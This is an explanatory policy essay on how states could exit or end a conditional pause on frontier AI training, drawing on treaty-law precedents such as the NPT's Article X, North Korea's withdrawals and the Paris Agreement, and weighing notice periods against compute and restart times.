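# Withdrawal and lapse clauses in a conditional AI pause

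## What a conditional AI pause is and the ways it can end

A conditional AI pause is a commitment by states or companies to stop or limit frontier AI training, meaning the training of the most capable AI models of the day. The commitment binds each party only while specified others are also bound. To see why the terms of exit matter, suppose five states, A to E, have agreed to keep all AI training on their territory below a fixed scale. A and B have the strongest AI industries, C and D are some way behind, and E has large data centers but few developers. Two years in, D announces that it will resume training above that scale.

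The governments of A, B, C and E now have to work out what the agreement still requires. May A restart its own training tomorrow, only once D does, or not at all? Must D admit inspectors until its withdrawal takes effect? Does the pause continue among the four remaining states, and would it continue if only three remained? The answers depend on the exit terms the five states agreed to when they signed, and on the general law of treaties for anything those terms don't cover.

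### What the parties give up, and why on condition

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training is the automated process that sets the weights, and training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Frontier developers need thousands of expensive, specialized chips to do this arithmetic, so outsiders can monitor compute more easily than ideas. A compute limit caps the FLOP a developer may use to train a model. For example, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the scale of several near-frontier models of 2025.

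Such a limit slows AI development but doesn't stop it. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better training data and algorithms would keep improving models even under a low ceiling. So if D left after two years, it would probably not resume where it stopped, because the same chips would by then yield a more capable model.

The pause is conditional because pausing alone is unattractive. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. A conditional pause addresses this pressure with an activation threshold, which is the participation needed before the pause binds anyone. In the invented case, the threshold might be four of the five states, including A and B. Until the threshold is met, a state that has signed may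 train as it likes.

No government appears to have signed a conditional AI pause as of early December 2026. The closest thing is Donald Trump's announcement in November that he and Xi Jinping will set "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details or dates. That same week, Trump rejected any global regulation that could restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The voluntary White House accord with AI companies concerns internal controls, auditors and board reviews, judging by the milestones in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Even Anthropic's chief executive, who wants the industry to slow down, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier,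 Part 2*, 2026).

### Six ways to end or shrink a pause

People often use the "collapse" of a pause to mean any of several events, which have different legal effects. The table shows each event in the five-state case.

| Term | What happens | Who still has to observe the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | D trains above the limit while still a party | All five, D included, until the others lawfully respond |
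| Withdrawal | D gives notice under the exit terms, keeps to the limit until the notice runs out, then leaves | A, B, C and E |
| Suspension | The parties stop applying some or all of the obligations for a time, and the agreement stays in being | Depends on which obligations they suspend, and for whom |
| Lapse | D's departure takes participation below a stated level, and the pause ends for the remaining parties | Nobody |
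| Planned expiry | The agreed term, say five years, runs out without an extension | Nobody |
| Termination by agreement | All five decide together to end the pause | Nobody |

Here, defection means resuming restricted AI work, whether in breach of the agreement or after withdrawing from it. A state can withdraw without defecting. For example, D might leave because it resents the inspections and then train no large models for years, although the other states could hardly count on that.

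Lapse and termination by agreement both free every party, but only termination needs a decision. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 rulebook for agreements between states, allows termination at any time by consent of all the parties after consultation, so a single state that objects can block it. Lapse happens automatically once its condition has failed. A, B, C and E might all prefer to continue without D, but their pause would still end if the clause they signed years earlier required five parties.

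Planned expiry is attractive because nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived. Finke describes a version in which the signatories meet at the end of the term and vote on an extension. The weakness, in his view, is that developers who expect the vote to fail will spend the last part of the term preparing to restart faster, and the parties may then need additional restrictions to stop them.

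Finke also distinguishes two reasons for ending an agreement: it has achieved its purpose, or a signatory wants to leave before it has. The arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed deal mainly with early departure. An AI pause would also need terms for ending once it has succeeded, but the case of D involves early departure, and existing treaties offer the most guidance on that.

### Why the others care whether D withdraws or cheats

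Either way D ends up training large models. For the states that stay, the route D takes makes a considerable difference. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, a legal study of how states leave agreements, describes withdrawal as a formal, public and lawful act that usually requires only notice to the other parties. Breach is unlawful, and states that breach commonly try to hide it. (Helfer allows for "noisy" breaches, in which a state violates a treaty openly to force a revision, but he considers them costlier than a threat to leave.)

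Open withdrawal gives the other parties time to respond. If D withdraws under a clause with six months' notice, A knows the earliest date on which D may lawfully train, whereas if D cheats, A may learn of it only after the new model exists. How often that would happen depends on how well the parties can verify what each other's chips are doing. Helfer asks why a government would ever leave openly when it could cheat with little chance of detection.

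When one party commits a serious breach, treaty law lets the others suspend or abandon the agreement, within limits designed to prevent a spiral of breach and counter-breach. They have no such right after a lawful withdrawal, because nobody has broken the agreement. Suppose the five states wrote only an ordinary exit clause. If D cheated, A would have a recognized ground for seeking release from its own limit. But if D withdrew lawfully, A, B, C and E would have to keep observing the limit while D trained, unless they withdrew too. A pause that is meant to be conditional therefore needs its own rule for what happens when a party lawfully leaves.

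Penalties differ in the same way. A state that has properly withdrawn does not have to defend its later conduct before the treaty's tribunal, and the treaty's sanctions no longer apply to it. The remaining members can try to deny it the benefits of membership, but Helfer notes that their ability to do so depends on the activity and on whether its effects spill over to outsiders. The benefits of an AI pause look hard to deny, because the main one is that other states hold back, and A cannot hold back toward B while racing against D. D would benefit from the restraint of the remaining four for as long as they kept it up.

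The damage to a withdrawing state's reputation is harder to predict. Helfer expects a state that follows the exit procedure and explains its decision to lose relatively little standing, but he thinks abandoning a broad package of obligations can do more lasting damage than breaking one specific commitment. Leaving a pause on frontier AI would probably be conspicuous enough to do this kind of damage. That matters a good deal if Finke is right that signatories with no technical means of halting each other's training would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

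Breach and withdrawal also differ in who acts. A legislature, an agency, a court or a private firm can cause a breach, sometimes through inattention. A company in D, for example, might exceed the compute limit without its government's knowledge. Withdrawal is always a decision of the state. In the United States, the conventional view is that the president can make that decision without Congress, provided that the withdrawal is valid under international law. The other states can therefore read a notice of withdrawal as national policy, but they need to investigate a violation before they know what it means.

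An attempted withdrawal can also be a breach. If D announces its departure on Monday and starts a large training run on Tuesday, ignoring the notice period, the withdrawal is ineffective under international law. D is still a party and is in breach, even if it has been open about its intentions. A valid withdrawal also does not excuse violations that D committed before it took effect.

### Five choices in an exit clause

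Exit terms vary widely between treaties, which Helfer takes as a sign that governments may care as much about the conditions for leaving a treaty as about what it requires. The drafters of a conditional pause must settle five things.

The first question is who may leave, and for what reasons. The parties could let anyone leave at will, allow a state to withdraw when it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests (a supreme-interests clause), or leave exit out of the text. If the text doesn't mention exit, the presumption under the Vienna Convention is that no party may withdraw, unless the parties evidently intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Lawyers still disagree about what it takes to overcome that presumption, and some states have left anyway, as Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 (it returned within a few years).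 An AI pause without an exit clause would probably not stop a determined D from leaving, but it would make D's departure a breach, with the different legal consequences already described.

The notice period is the time between announcing a withdrawal and the withdrawal taking effect. Its value depends on restart time, which is how long a paused party needs to resume frontier training once it is allowed to. Suppose A needs six months to reassemble its chips and staff, while D gives one month's notice and is ready to train the day it leaves. Even if A may begin preparing as soon as the notice arrives, D can train for five months before A resumes. Finke proposes a notice period of four months.

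By default, a state that leaves the pause is freed from future obligations and keeps only those that arose before its exit took effect. If A and B want inspectors to stay in D's data centers for a year after it leaves, or want D to return the chips it received as a reward for joining, they have to write that into the original terms, because D will have little reason to agree to it later.

The fourth choice, when the pause ends for everyone, is the most specific to a conditional agreement. The lapse threshold is the level of participation below which the pause lapses, and it need not equal the activation threshold. The five states might require four members to start the pause but only three to keep it going, so the pause would continue for the rest if D left. They might also name indispensable parties. If the pause lapses whenever A or B leaves, B's withdrawal would end it even though four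 states would remain, but C and D could both leave without ending it.

Last, the drafters decide what the parties may do short of ending the pause. They could suspend some duties for a few months, or raise the compute limit for everyone by a set amount while keeping the inspections. Finke's model of relaxation uses gradual increases of this kind to respond to falling risk, but they could also be used to respond to a party's departure. Under the Vienna Convention, a party may exercise a right to withdraw or suspend only for the treaty as a whole, unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree. The drafters therefore have to include partial responses in the text, or the parties must negotiate them during a crisis.

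A careless answer to one of these questions can undermine a good answer to another. If the pause lapses on the day D announces its withdrawal, rather than the day the withdrawal takes effect, a long notice period gives the others no extra time, because everyone is free to race immediately.

### Two claims about easy exit

People who favor easy exit argue that it makes states more willing to sign. No government can know what AI will look like in three years or what its rivals will be doing, so it will hesitate to accept a strict limit that it cannot get out of. Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy, because states that can renounce a commitment if it turns out badly can risk making a deeper one. Finke reasons similarly about AI, where a state's view of the risks and benefits may change faster than in other fields. He expects signatories to prefer agreements with a plausible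 way out, and to be more likely to violate an agreement that constrains them too tightly. On this view, A and B might never have joined the five-state pause without a usable exit.

Critics of easy exit focus on what happens once the treaty is in force. Helfer acknowledges that the same insurance then makes opportunism possible. In an AI pause, the danger is that D's departure gives the others a reason to leave too. C, which was level with D, now expects to fall behind and gives notice. B sees two competitors training and starts to doubt that A will wait. The pause could be over within a few months, although only D had wanted to end it.

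## Grounds for leaving and the supreme-interests clause

How easily D could start such a run of departures depends first on the reasons it must have for leaving. Most treaties require none. According to Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012), a typical notice of withdrawal is a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives the treaty's name and the date of departure. Arms-control treaties are the main exception. Several have a supreme-interests clause, and Finke proposes a similar one for an AI agreement.

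### Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, phrase by phrase

The best-known version of this clause is Article X(1) of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and all parties promise to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty entered into force in 1970. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), it has 191 parties.

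The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose official text is published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), gives each party the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". A party can therefore withdraw on its own authority, without anyone's consent. Joyner (2012), who asked whether Iran could leave, counts the NPT among the treaties that expressly let a party end its obligations unilaterally.

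The right applies if the party "decides that extraordinary events" have occurred. "Extraordinary" seems to exclude costs that everyone expected at signing, but the verb makes the leaving state the judge of what qualifies. Helfer finds the same arrangement across arms control. The treaties require a state to explain its decision, and they generally let that state determine whether the facts justify it. (For more on these clauses he refers readers to a 1972 study of arms-control agreements by the legal scholar Abram Chayes.)

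The events must be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty", which on a plain reading rules out a trade war or a quarrel over fishing. They must also "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", and the tense suggests the danger must already exist. The treaty doesn't define supreme interests. National survival would surely count and slower economic growth probably wouldn't, but here too the leaving state decides.

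The remaining requirements are procedural. The state must notify all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance and state the events it is relying on. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) point out that the drafters based Article X(1) on the withdrawal clause of the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground and under water. Hansard's *HC Deb 25 July 1963 vol 681 c1962* (1963) reproduces that clause, which already contained the language on sovereignty and extraordinary events and the three-month notice period. The NPT's drafters added the notice to the Security Council and the written reasons, but they gave no one the power to decide whether those reasons were sufficient. The Council may act under its own powers if it sees a threat to peace, but Article X does not empower it to approve or reject a withdrawal.

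Some lawyers nevertheless stress the limits on the right. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) call it "qualified", and Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) describe Article X as "not unconditional" in the subtitle of *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*. Joyner's reading is compatible with theirs. The conditions are real, but other states can check only the procedural ones. They can count the days of notice and see whether the statement names any events. If a state claims in plain bad faith that its supreme interests are at stake, other states can protest, but the treaty provides no tribunal to hold it to its obligations.

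### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea is the only state to have invoked Article X, and it did so twice. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, soon suspected that North Korea had not declared all its plutonium. It asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it announced its withdrawal.

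On 11 May, within the notice period, the Security Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to reconsider and to readmit inspectors. At China's insistence, the resolution did not mention sanctions. North Korea then held direct talks with the United States, and on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it suspended its withdrawal. In 1994 it agreed to freeze and dismantle its reactors in return for reactors of another type. Helfer counts bargaining leverage among the common reasons for leaving a treaty or threatening to, and North Korea's notice worked well as leverage.

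On 10 January 2003 North Korea ended the suspension and declared that it was leaving at once. Its stated reasons, as Finke summarizes them, were hostile American policy and a resolution by the IAEA. North Korea argued that it had used up all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

Whether that argument holds depends on how the 1993 suspension affected North Korea's notice of withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke its notice at any time before the withdrawal takes effect. If North Korea had revoked its notice, it needed to give a new one in 2003 and wait another three months. If it had only paused the notice period, it could claim that the period was nearly over, although Article X doesn't provide for a pause. Objectors have a stronger case on this point than on North Korea's reasons for leaving, which Article X left North Korea to judge.

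The dispute remains unresolved. Finke notes that many parties do not recognize North Korea's withdrawal. The United States regards North Korea as violating the treaty, a position that presupposes it is still a party. According to Ford in the *Fletcher Forum*, the Security Council took no action until North Korea's first nuclear test, three years after the exit. A press kit from UNODA (2010) records that withdrawal was on the agenda of the parties' review conferences in 2005 and 2010. Ford thinks the issue has languished since, despite proposals to address it.

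An AI pause could hardly survive a delay that long. If D left and the others contested its notice, it could train several generations of models while they argued about whether it was still a party.

### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted defenses against long-range missiles, is a closer precedent for an AI pause. Finke sees a resemblance because the treaty limited future as well as existing technology, and because each side gave up a possible military advantage. Its exit clause used the same test of extraordinary events and supreme interests as the NPT.

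The United States left in 2002. In a public statement, separate from the formal notice to Russia, President George W. Bush gave two reasons. The treaty hindered the development of defenses against future missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states, and world politics had changed since the Soviet collapse. He did not cite a Russian violation in either reason. Neither reason seems to involve a sudden event, since the attacks had not happened and the Soviet Union had collapsed a decade earlier, but the clause did not prevent the withdrawal.

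A paused state could adapt this argument with few changes. State A might say that the compute limit prevents it from training the models it needs to defend its power grid against AI-assisted attacks from outside the pause. Its complaint would be about the limit itself, which it accepted knowingly, but A would still judge whether the situation was extraordinary.

### Iran's threats and the 2026 Review Conference

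Iran has not withdrawn from the NPT, but Iranian politicians have repeatedly threatened to do so since the United States and Israel began a new round of strikes on 28 February 2026. In September the IAEA's board voted, over Chinese and Russian objections, to report Iran to the Security Council for breaking its inspection obligations, the first such step in 20 years according to the Savage Minds blog post *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. A lawmaker cited this referral when announcing that a withdrawal bill was ready, according to Mehr News Agency's *NPT withdrawal bill submitted to parliament presiding board*. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that the chairman of parliament's security committee has promised to pass such a bill by urgent procedure once the state decides to leave. In late November the foreign ministry's spokesman said that the ministry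 had received no such decision and that Iran remained bound by the treaty, according to Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

Iran could easily write its statement of reasons. The bombing of nuclear sites is clearly related to the treaty's subject, and a country under attack can credibly claim a danger to its supreme interests. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports that the secretary of Iran's national security council has said Iran may leave if military action resumes, which makes the right of withdrawal a kind of deterrent. Some other arguments fit Article X less well. The Russian newspaper Kommersant mentions a threat to leave over attacks in the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route. According to the news site Minval Politika, one lawmaker maintained that the strikes had already pushed Iran out of the treaty, so it no longer needed to announce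 anything. But Iran has not notified the other parties and the Security Council, so it is still a member, as its own foreign ministry accepts.

A different exit clause might have kept Iran bound until the war ended. Finke explains that under the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is party to an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends, even if it has given notice. Other states can see for themselves whether a country is at war, but not whether its supreme interests are at stake. But such a rule stops a state from leaving when it feels most threatened, and some governments would refuse to sign on those terms.

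Iran stays in the treaty but keeps inspectors out. Its nuclear chief said on 29 November that inspectors could not return until the IAEA condemned the attacks. A party to an AI pause could similarly remain a member while closing its data centers to inspection, and rules about grounds for leaving would not prevent this.

The NPT's parties have struggled to respond jointly to any of this. Their Review Conference ended on 22 May 2026, the third in a row to fail to agree on a document. According to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, while Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped a condemnation of the attacks on its facilities. The drafters had also removed a paragraph on North Korea's weapons program,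 apparently because Russia objected. The conference president then sought agreement only on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The next conference is due in 2031.

The parties' legal obligations continue despite the failure. But the failure shows the risk of letting the members of an AI pause decide by consensus whether a state's reasons for leaving are good enough, since that state or a friendly one could block the decision.

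### If the text is silent

Helfer cites a study of 142 agreements in which more than half of those on security had no exit clause. If the five states signed a pause agreement without one, D would have to look for grounds to leave in three articles of the Vienna Convention.

Under Article 54, the parties can release one of them or end the treaty if they all consent. To leave this way, D would need A, B, C and E to agree.

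The presumption against withdrawal comes from Article 56, whose wording was a compromise among the lawyers who prepared the Convention. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, had proposed permitting withdrawal from trade treaties, alliances and agreements on technical or scientific cooperation, but not from treaties of peace or disarmament. An AI pause would not fit neatly into either group. It most resembles disarmament, which favors the states that want to hold D to its promise. D could reply that a pause is temporary by definition, and Waldock would have allowed withdrawal from treaties in neither group if the parties clearly intended them to apply only temporarily.

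In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human-rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN committee that oversees the covenant concluded that no party could leave. It reasoned that the omission was deliberate, because states had put exit clauses into other human-rights treaties of the same period. The UN Secretary-General also concluded that North Korea could not leave, because Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties required the consent of every party, and Denmark was among the states that withheld it. North Korea appears to have given in, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report to the committee. Drafters who want a pause without exit should therefore prohibit withdrawal expressly, or at least leave a record that they considered an exit clause and rejected it.

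To invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62, D would have to show that the parties did not foresee the change, that the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Finke believes that an outsider gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the members is a likely case, but this seems doubtful. He is discussing the danger before any such treaty exists, so D could hardly call it unforeseen. The compute limit would also require the same of D as before, even if obeying it had become more dangerous. Helfer observed in his earlier study that claims of changed circumstances are read narrowly in international law. A government that worries about outsiders would do better to insist on an express clause.

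### What would count as an AI emergency?

Suppose the five states copy the wording of Article X, and D discovers a rival's secret training run above the limit. The run is clearly related to the treaty's subject matter, and if it is large enough it may threaten D's security. If the rival is a party, its breach also gives D rights under general treaty law, so D needs the exit clause mainly when the rival is not a party, or when the evidence is too weak or too sensitive to prove a breach. D could also most easily invent a threat in those cases, by citing intelligence that it says it cannot share.

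An outsider catching up is harder to classify. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building the data center. The consequences could be grave, but the members might have expected this for years, so "extraordinary events" would be an odd description. They could avoid the dispute by agreeing in advance on a measurable ground for withdrawal, such as an outsider's possession of a stated amount of computing power.

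Economic loss alone is the weakest ground for leaving, because every member agreed to forgo growth. Finke assumes that governments would expect unrestricted AI to raise growth substantially and for a long time, so the loss would increase every year but surprise no one. D could still declare the loss a matter of supreme interest, perhaps by arguing that a poorer country cannot defend itself.

The outcome in each case depends on who judges the ground, as the table shows.

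| Event | D judges for itself | A technical body certifies the event | The pause gives no exit right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's secret training run | D may leave on its own assessment, even on thin evidence | D may leave if inspectors confirm a run above the limit | D may respond to a breach by a party, but has no clear remedy against an outsider |
| An outsider catching up | D may leave when it considers the threat serious | D may leave once the outsider passes the stated level | D needs everyone's consent or a doubtful claim under Article 62 |
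| Mere economic loss | D may leave if it is willing to call the loss a threat to its supreme interests | D must stay, unless the text lists economic loss as a ground | D must stay, unless everyone consents |

Certification would stop many of the pretexts that a self-judged clause lets through, but governments may not accept it. Finke considers a similar arrangement, in which an expert council decides when to relax an AI agreement. He warns that a government might weigh risks differently from the council, or be more or less cautious, and would then see the council's power as a limit on its sovereignty. This objection is stronger for exit, because D would be asking for permission to protect itself. Iran's case suggests that the certifying body could also be divided or distrusted. The IAEA's board split along political lines over the referral, and Iran accuses the agency's head of passing sensitive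 information to the United States and Israel.

A technical body would be better suited to narrow questions of fact. Inspectors may be able to establish whether a training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, but they have no special competence to decide what a country's supreme interests are. The treaty could therefore require the body to certify that the event occurred and let the state judge how serious it is. The treaty would also need to set a deadline for the ruling, since a rival might finish training while the body deliberated.

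### Leaving exit out altogether

Finke's proposal includes a withdrawal clause largely to protect members against an outsider with a realistic chance of building frontier AI. If there were no such outsider, he would omit the clause, because he thinks the controversies over the NPT and the ABM Treaty count against having one. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and armament of warships, as a favorable example and considers it relatively successful.

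The example supports a narrower conclusion than Finke's. The naval treaty allowed withdrawal, but only after about 14 years. From then on, any signatory could give notice without a reason, and its notice would end the treaty for everyone. Japan eventually gave such notice. The treaty is better evidence that major powers will accept a long period with no exit than that they will give up exit permanently. Finke's own AI agreement would run for five years before the parties decided whether to extend it, so omitting withdrawal would lock them in only for that term, which is a more modest and more plausible demand than giving up exit permanently.

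The usual reply is that states leave anyway. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization, which had no exit clause. In 1971 Senegal renounced two conventions on the law of the sea, saying they benefited richer countries. Britain objected that Senegal had no right to leave them. Helfer notes that the states that quit international organizations soon came back, accepted the description of their absence as a temporary break in participation, and paid part of the dues they had missed. Leaving an AI pause would be harder to reverse, because D could rejoin after a year and still have the models it had trained in the meantime.

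North Korea's conduct offers only weak support for Finke. It stayed in the human-rights covenant, which had no exit clause, and left the NPT, which had one, but staying in the covenant placed little burden on it, whereas the NPT prohibited the weapon it wanted. Omitting the exit right from an AI pause might hold back an undecided government, but a determined one would have less reason to announce its plans, because the announcement would amount to admitting a breach.

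## Notice periods and the duties of a departing party

If the parties allow withdrawal, the departing party will usually have to serve a notice period first, and the drafters can impose duties on it during that period. Arms-control treaties have mostly set short notice periods with few duties.

### How much notice existing treaties require

| Treaty | Subject | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, 1968) | Spread of nuclear weapons | 3 months |
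| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Ban on biological weapons | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Ban on chemical weapons | 90 days |
| New START (2010) | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 3 months |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Defenses against long-range missiles | 6 months |
| INF Treaty (1987) | American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | 6 months |
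| START (1991) | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 6 months |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Unarmed observation flights over members' territory | 6 months |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Military and other uses of space | 1 year |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Ban on nuclear weapons | 12 months |

Finke's survey gives the notice periods for the two START treaties, the biological weapons convention and the nuclear ban treaty. Scher and colleagues give the periods for the chemical weapons and outer space treaties. The withdrawal articles of the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties each require six months' notice. Finke lists six months for the NPT, but Article X requires three.

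Every treaty in the table that the major nuclear powers joined, except the Outer Space Treaty, lets them withdraw on six months' notice or less. The nuclear ban treaty requires twelve months, but no state with nuclear weapons has signed it, so its members have no arsenals to go back to. A state can avoid even a short notice period by suspending its participation instead of withdrawing, as Russia did with New START, which requires three months' notice.

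Outside arms control, notice tends to be longer. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) covers 86 agreements. These are apparently the treaties with an exit clause in the random sample of 142 mentioned earlier, since Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* puts the share with such a clause at 60 percent. Helfer reports that the usual notice was twelve or six months. Koremenos and Nau also found that notice tends to be longer when a treaty's members have an incentive to defect, as they clearly would in an AI pause. But most treaties in the sample had only two parties, and the correlation shows what drafters chose, not whether long notice kept anyone from leaving.

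Drafters rarely require more than a year's notice, even when the theory favors it. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, coded the exit clauses of 619 environmental agreements, where each member is tempted to let the others bear the cost. About 34 percent required exactly twelve months, just over a quarter required less, only about 2 percent required more, and the remaining 36 percent specified no notice period. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention also sets twelve months as the default for treaties that permit withdrawal but have no exit clause, which may partly explain why so many drafters chose it.

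### Whom the notice period protects

A long notice period mainly protects the states that stay. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) summarizes Koremenos and Nau as reasoning that one state's early withdrawal reduces what the others get from the agreement. Advance warning lets them adjust before that happens. It also makes a sudden, opportunistic exit less rewarding. Koremenos's later book, *The Continent of International Law* (2016), treats notice periods as one of the details that stop states from using flexible terms to disrupt cooperation. If D gave notice that it was leaving an AI pause, A could use the time to prepare its own data centers for training, or to find out what D wants and whether a concession would keep it in.

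The wait can also outlast the government that started it. In June 2017 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, which barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. The withdrawal therefore took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump stood for re-election. The United States rejoined under his successor 107 days later. Huikuri and Shim conclude that the exit clause essentially muted the withdrawal's real effect.

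The drafters of an AI pause shouldn't count on a repeat of this. Under the Paris Agreement each state sets its own emissions target, so staying in for three more years put little burden on the Trump administration. A compute limit would burden the leaving government every month, and it would be much more tempted to cheat while it waited. The United States has also given notice under the Paris Agreement a second time, so the delay achieved less than it seemed to in 2020.

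A lock-in like the one in the Paris Agreement does more than a notice period of the same length, at least at the start. Huikuri and Shim measure the two together as an "effective commitment period", the time a treaty would legally stay in force if a state moved to end it the day after ratification. For an early member of the Paris Agreement, this was about four years. If the five states barred withdrawal for one year and then required six months' notice, the period would be eighteen months. But from the second year on, the other states could count on only six months' notice.

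A short notice period protects the state that leaves. This matters most when D has a good reason to leave, for example because a state outside the pause is about to train a model above the limit. A twelve-month notice period would keep D bound while the outside state trained its model, and D might break the agreement rather than wait. The same clause has to apply to D in this case and A in the other, and no single notice period suits both.

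### Finke's derivation of four months

Unusually, Finke derives a notice period for an AI agreement from physical facts. His representative case is the outsider described earlier, which has just acquired its chips and is starting to build a data center for them. The members should at least have enough time to stay ahead of the outsider.

That time depends on how fast the outsider can build. Finke assumes that the compute limit is roughly what one American data center contributes to a frontier training run today. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, he gives twelve months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data center, and around four months as the fastest completion of any frontier facility so far. He sets the notice period at the lower figure, so a member that gives notice when the outsider breaks ground would be free to train by the time the outsider's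 data center is ready. Four months is short for a notice period, at the 28th percentile of Koremenos and Nau's 86 agreements.

Finke's four months are really a maximum, because they are based entirely on the needs of a member that wants to get out in time, and that member would be even safer with two months or none. The derivation doesn't show that four months would be enough for the states that stay, since Finke doesn't consider how long they need to respond when a member leaves.

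Four months looks too long even as a maximum, because it works only if the member notices the construction on the first day, decides at once and can train as soon as its notice ends. Suppose its intelligence services take a month to identify the site and its government takes another month to decide. The notice can then be at most two months if the outsider needs four months to build, or ten months if it needs twelve. The member can do its technical preparation during the notice period if the agreement allows it.

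The size of the compute limit matters even more. With the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, the outsider would need far less than a gigawatt facility. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. A thousand such chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues cite, about $500,000 for 16 chips, they would cost around $30 million, and they would fit in a small part of an existing data center. Construction time would therefore hardly delay an outsider, and Finke's method would give a notice period of a few weeks.

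Finke partly acknowledges this, noting that construction times could fall, particularly if the smallest data center the agreement restricts becomes easier to build. His figure also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power. If members could track chip sales worldwide, they would see the threat before construction began and could accept a longer notice period.

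The parties could also set two notice periods. They might, for example, require two months' notice once a technical body has certified that an outsider holds a stated amount of computing power, and twelve months' notice in all other cases. D could then leave quickly in the situation that worries Finke, and A would get a long warning if D left for reasons of its own. But D's quick exit would depend on a fast and trusted certification.

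### How notice affects the leaver's head start

For the states that stay, the important quantity is the leaver's head start, meaning how long it can train before they can. Suppose the agreement frees every party to train on the day the withdrawal takes effect, and the leaver has prepared during the notice period and starts that day. Its head start is then the others' response time minus the notice period, or zero if the notice period is longer. The response time runs from the day the notice arrives until the others are ready to train, so it includes the political decision as well as the restart time.

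The gap between the leading states determines how much a head start matters. Finke puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In the table, A leads B by seven months when one of them leaves, matching Finke's figure, and each month of head start moves the leaver forward by one month. This is crude, since the lead might shrink during a pause and a state that resumes training might progress faster or slower than before.

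| Notice | Response time of the state that stays | Leaver's head start | A's lead if B leaves | A's lead if A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | None | 7 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 8 months | B leads by 1 month | 15 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | None | 7 months | 7 months |

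If B leaves, it overtakes A only if its head start exceeds seven months, because A is already ahead. B has no lead to protect it if A leaves. On these figures, China would have a stronger interest in a long notice period than the United States would. The United States might still want one if the pause had been so thorough that restarting took a year, as in the fourth row.

The result changes if A must give its own notice instead of being freed automatically. Suppose A takes two months to decide and then serves the same notice period as B. If that period is long enough for A to prepare, B gets a two-month head start whether the agreement requires six months' notice or twelve, because a longer period delays both equally. A long notice period keeps A from falling behind only if A can be free on the same day as B.

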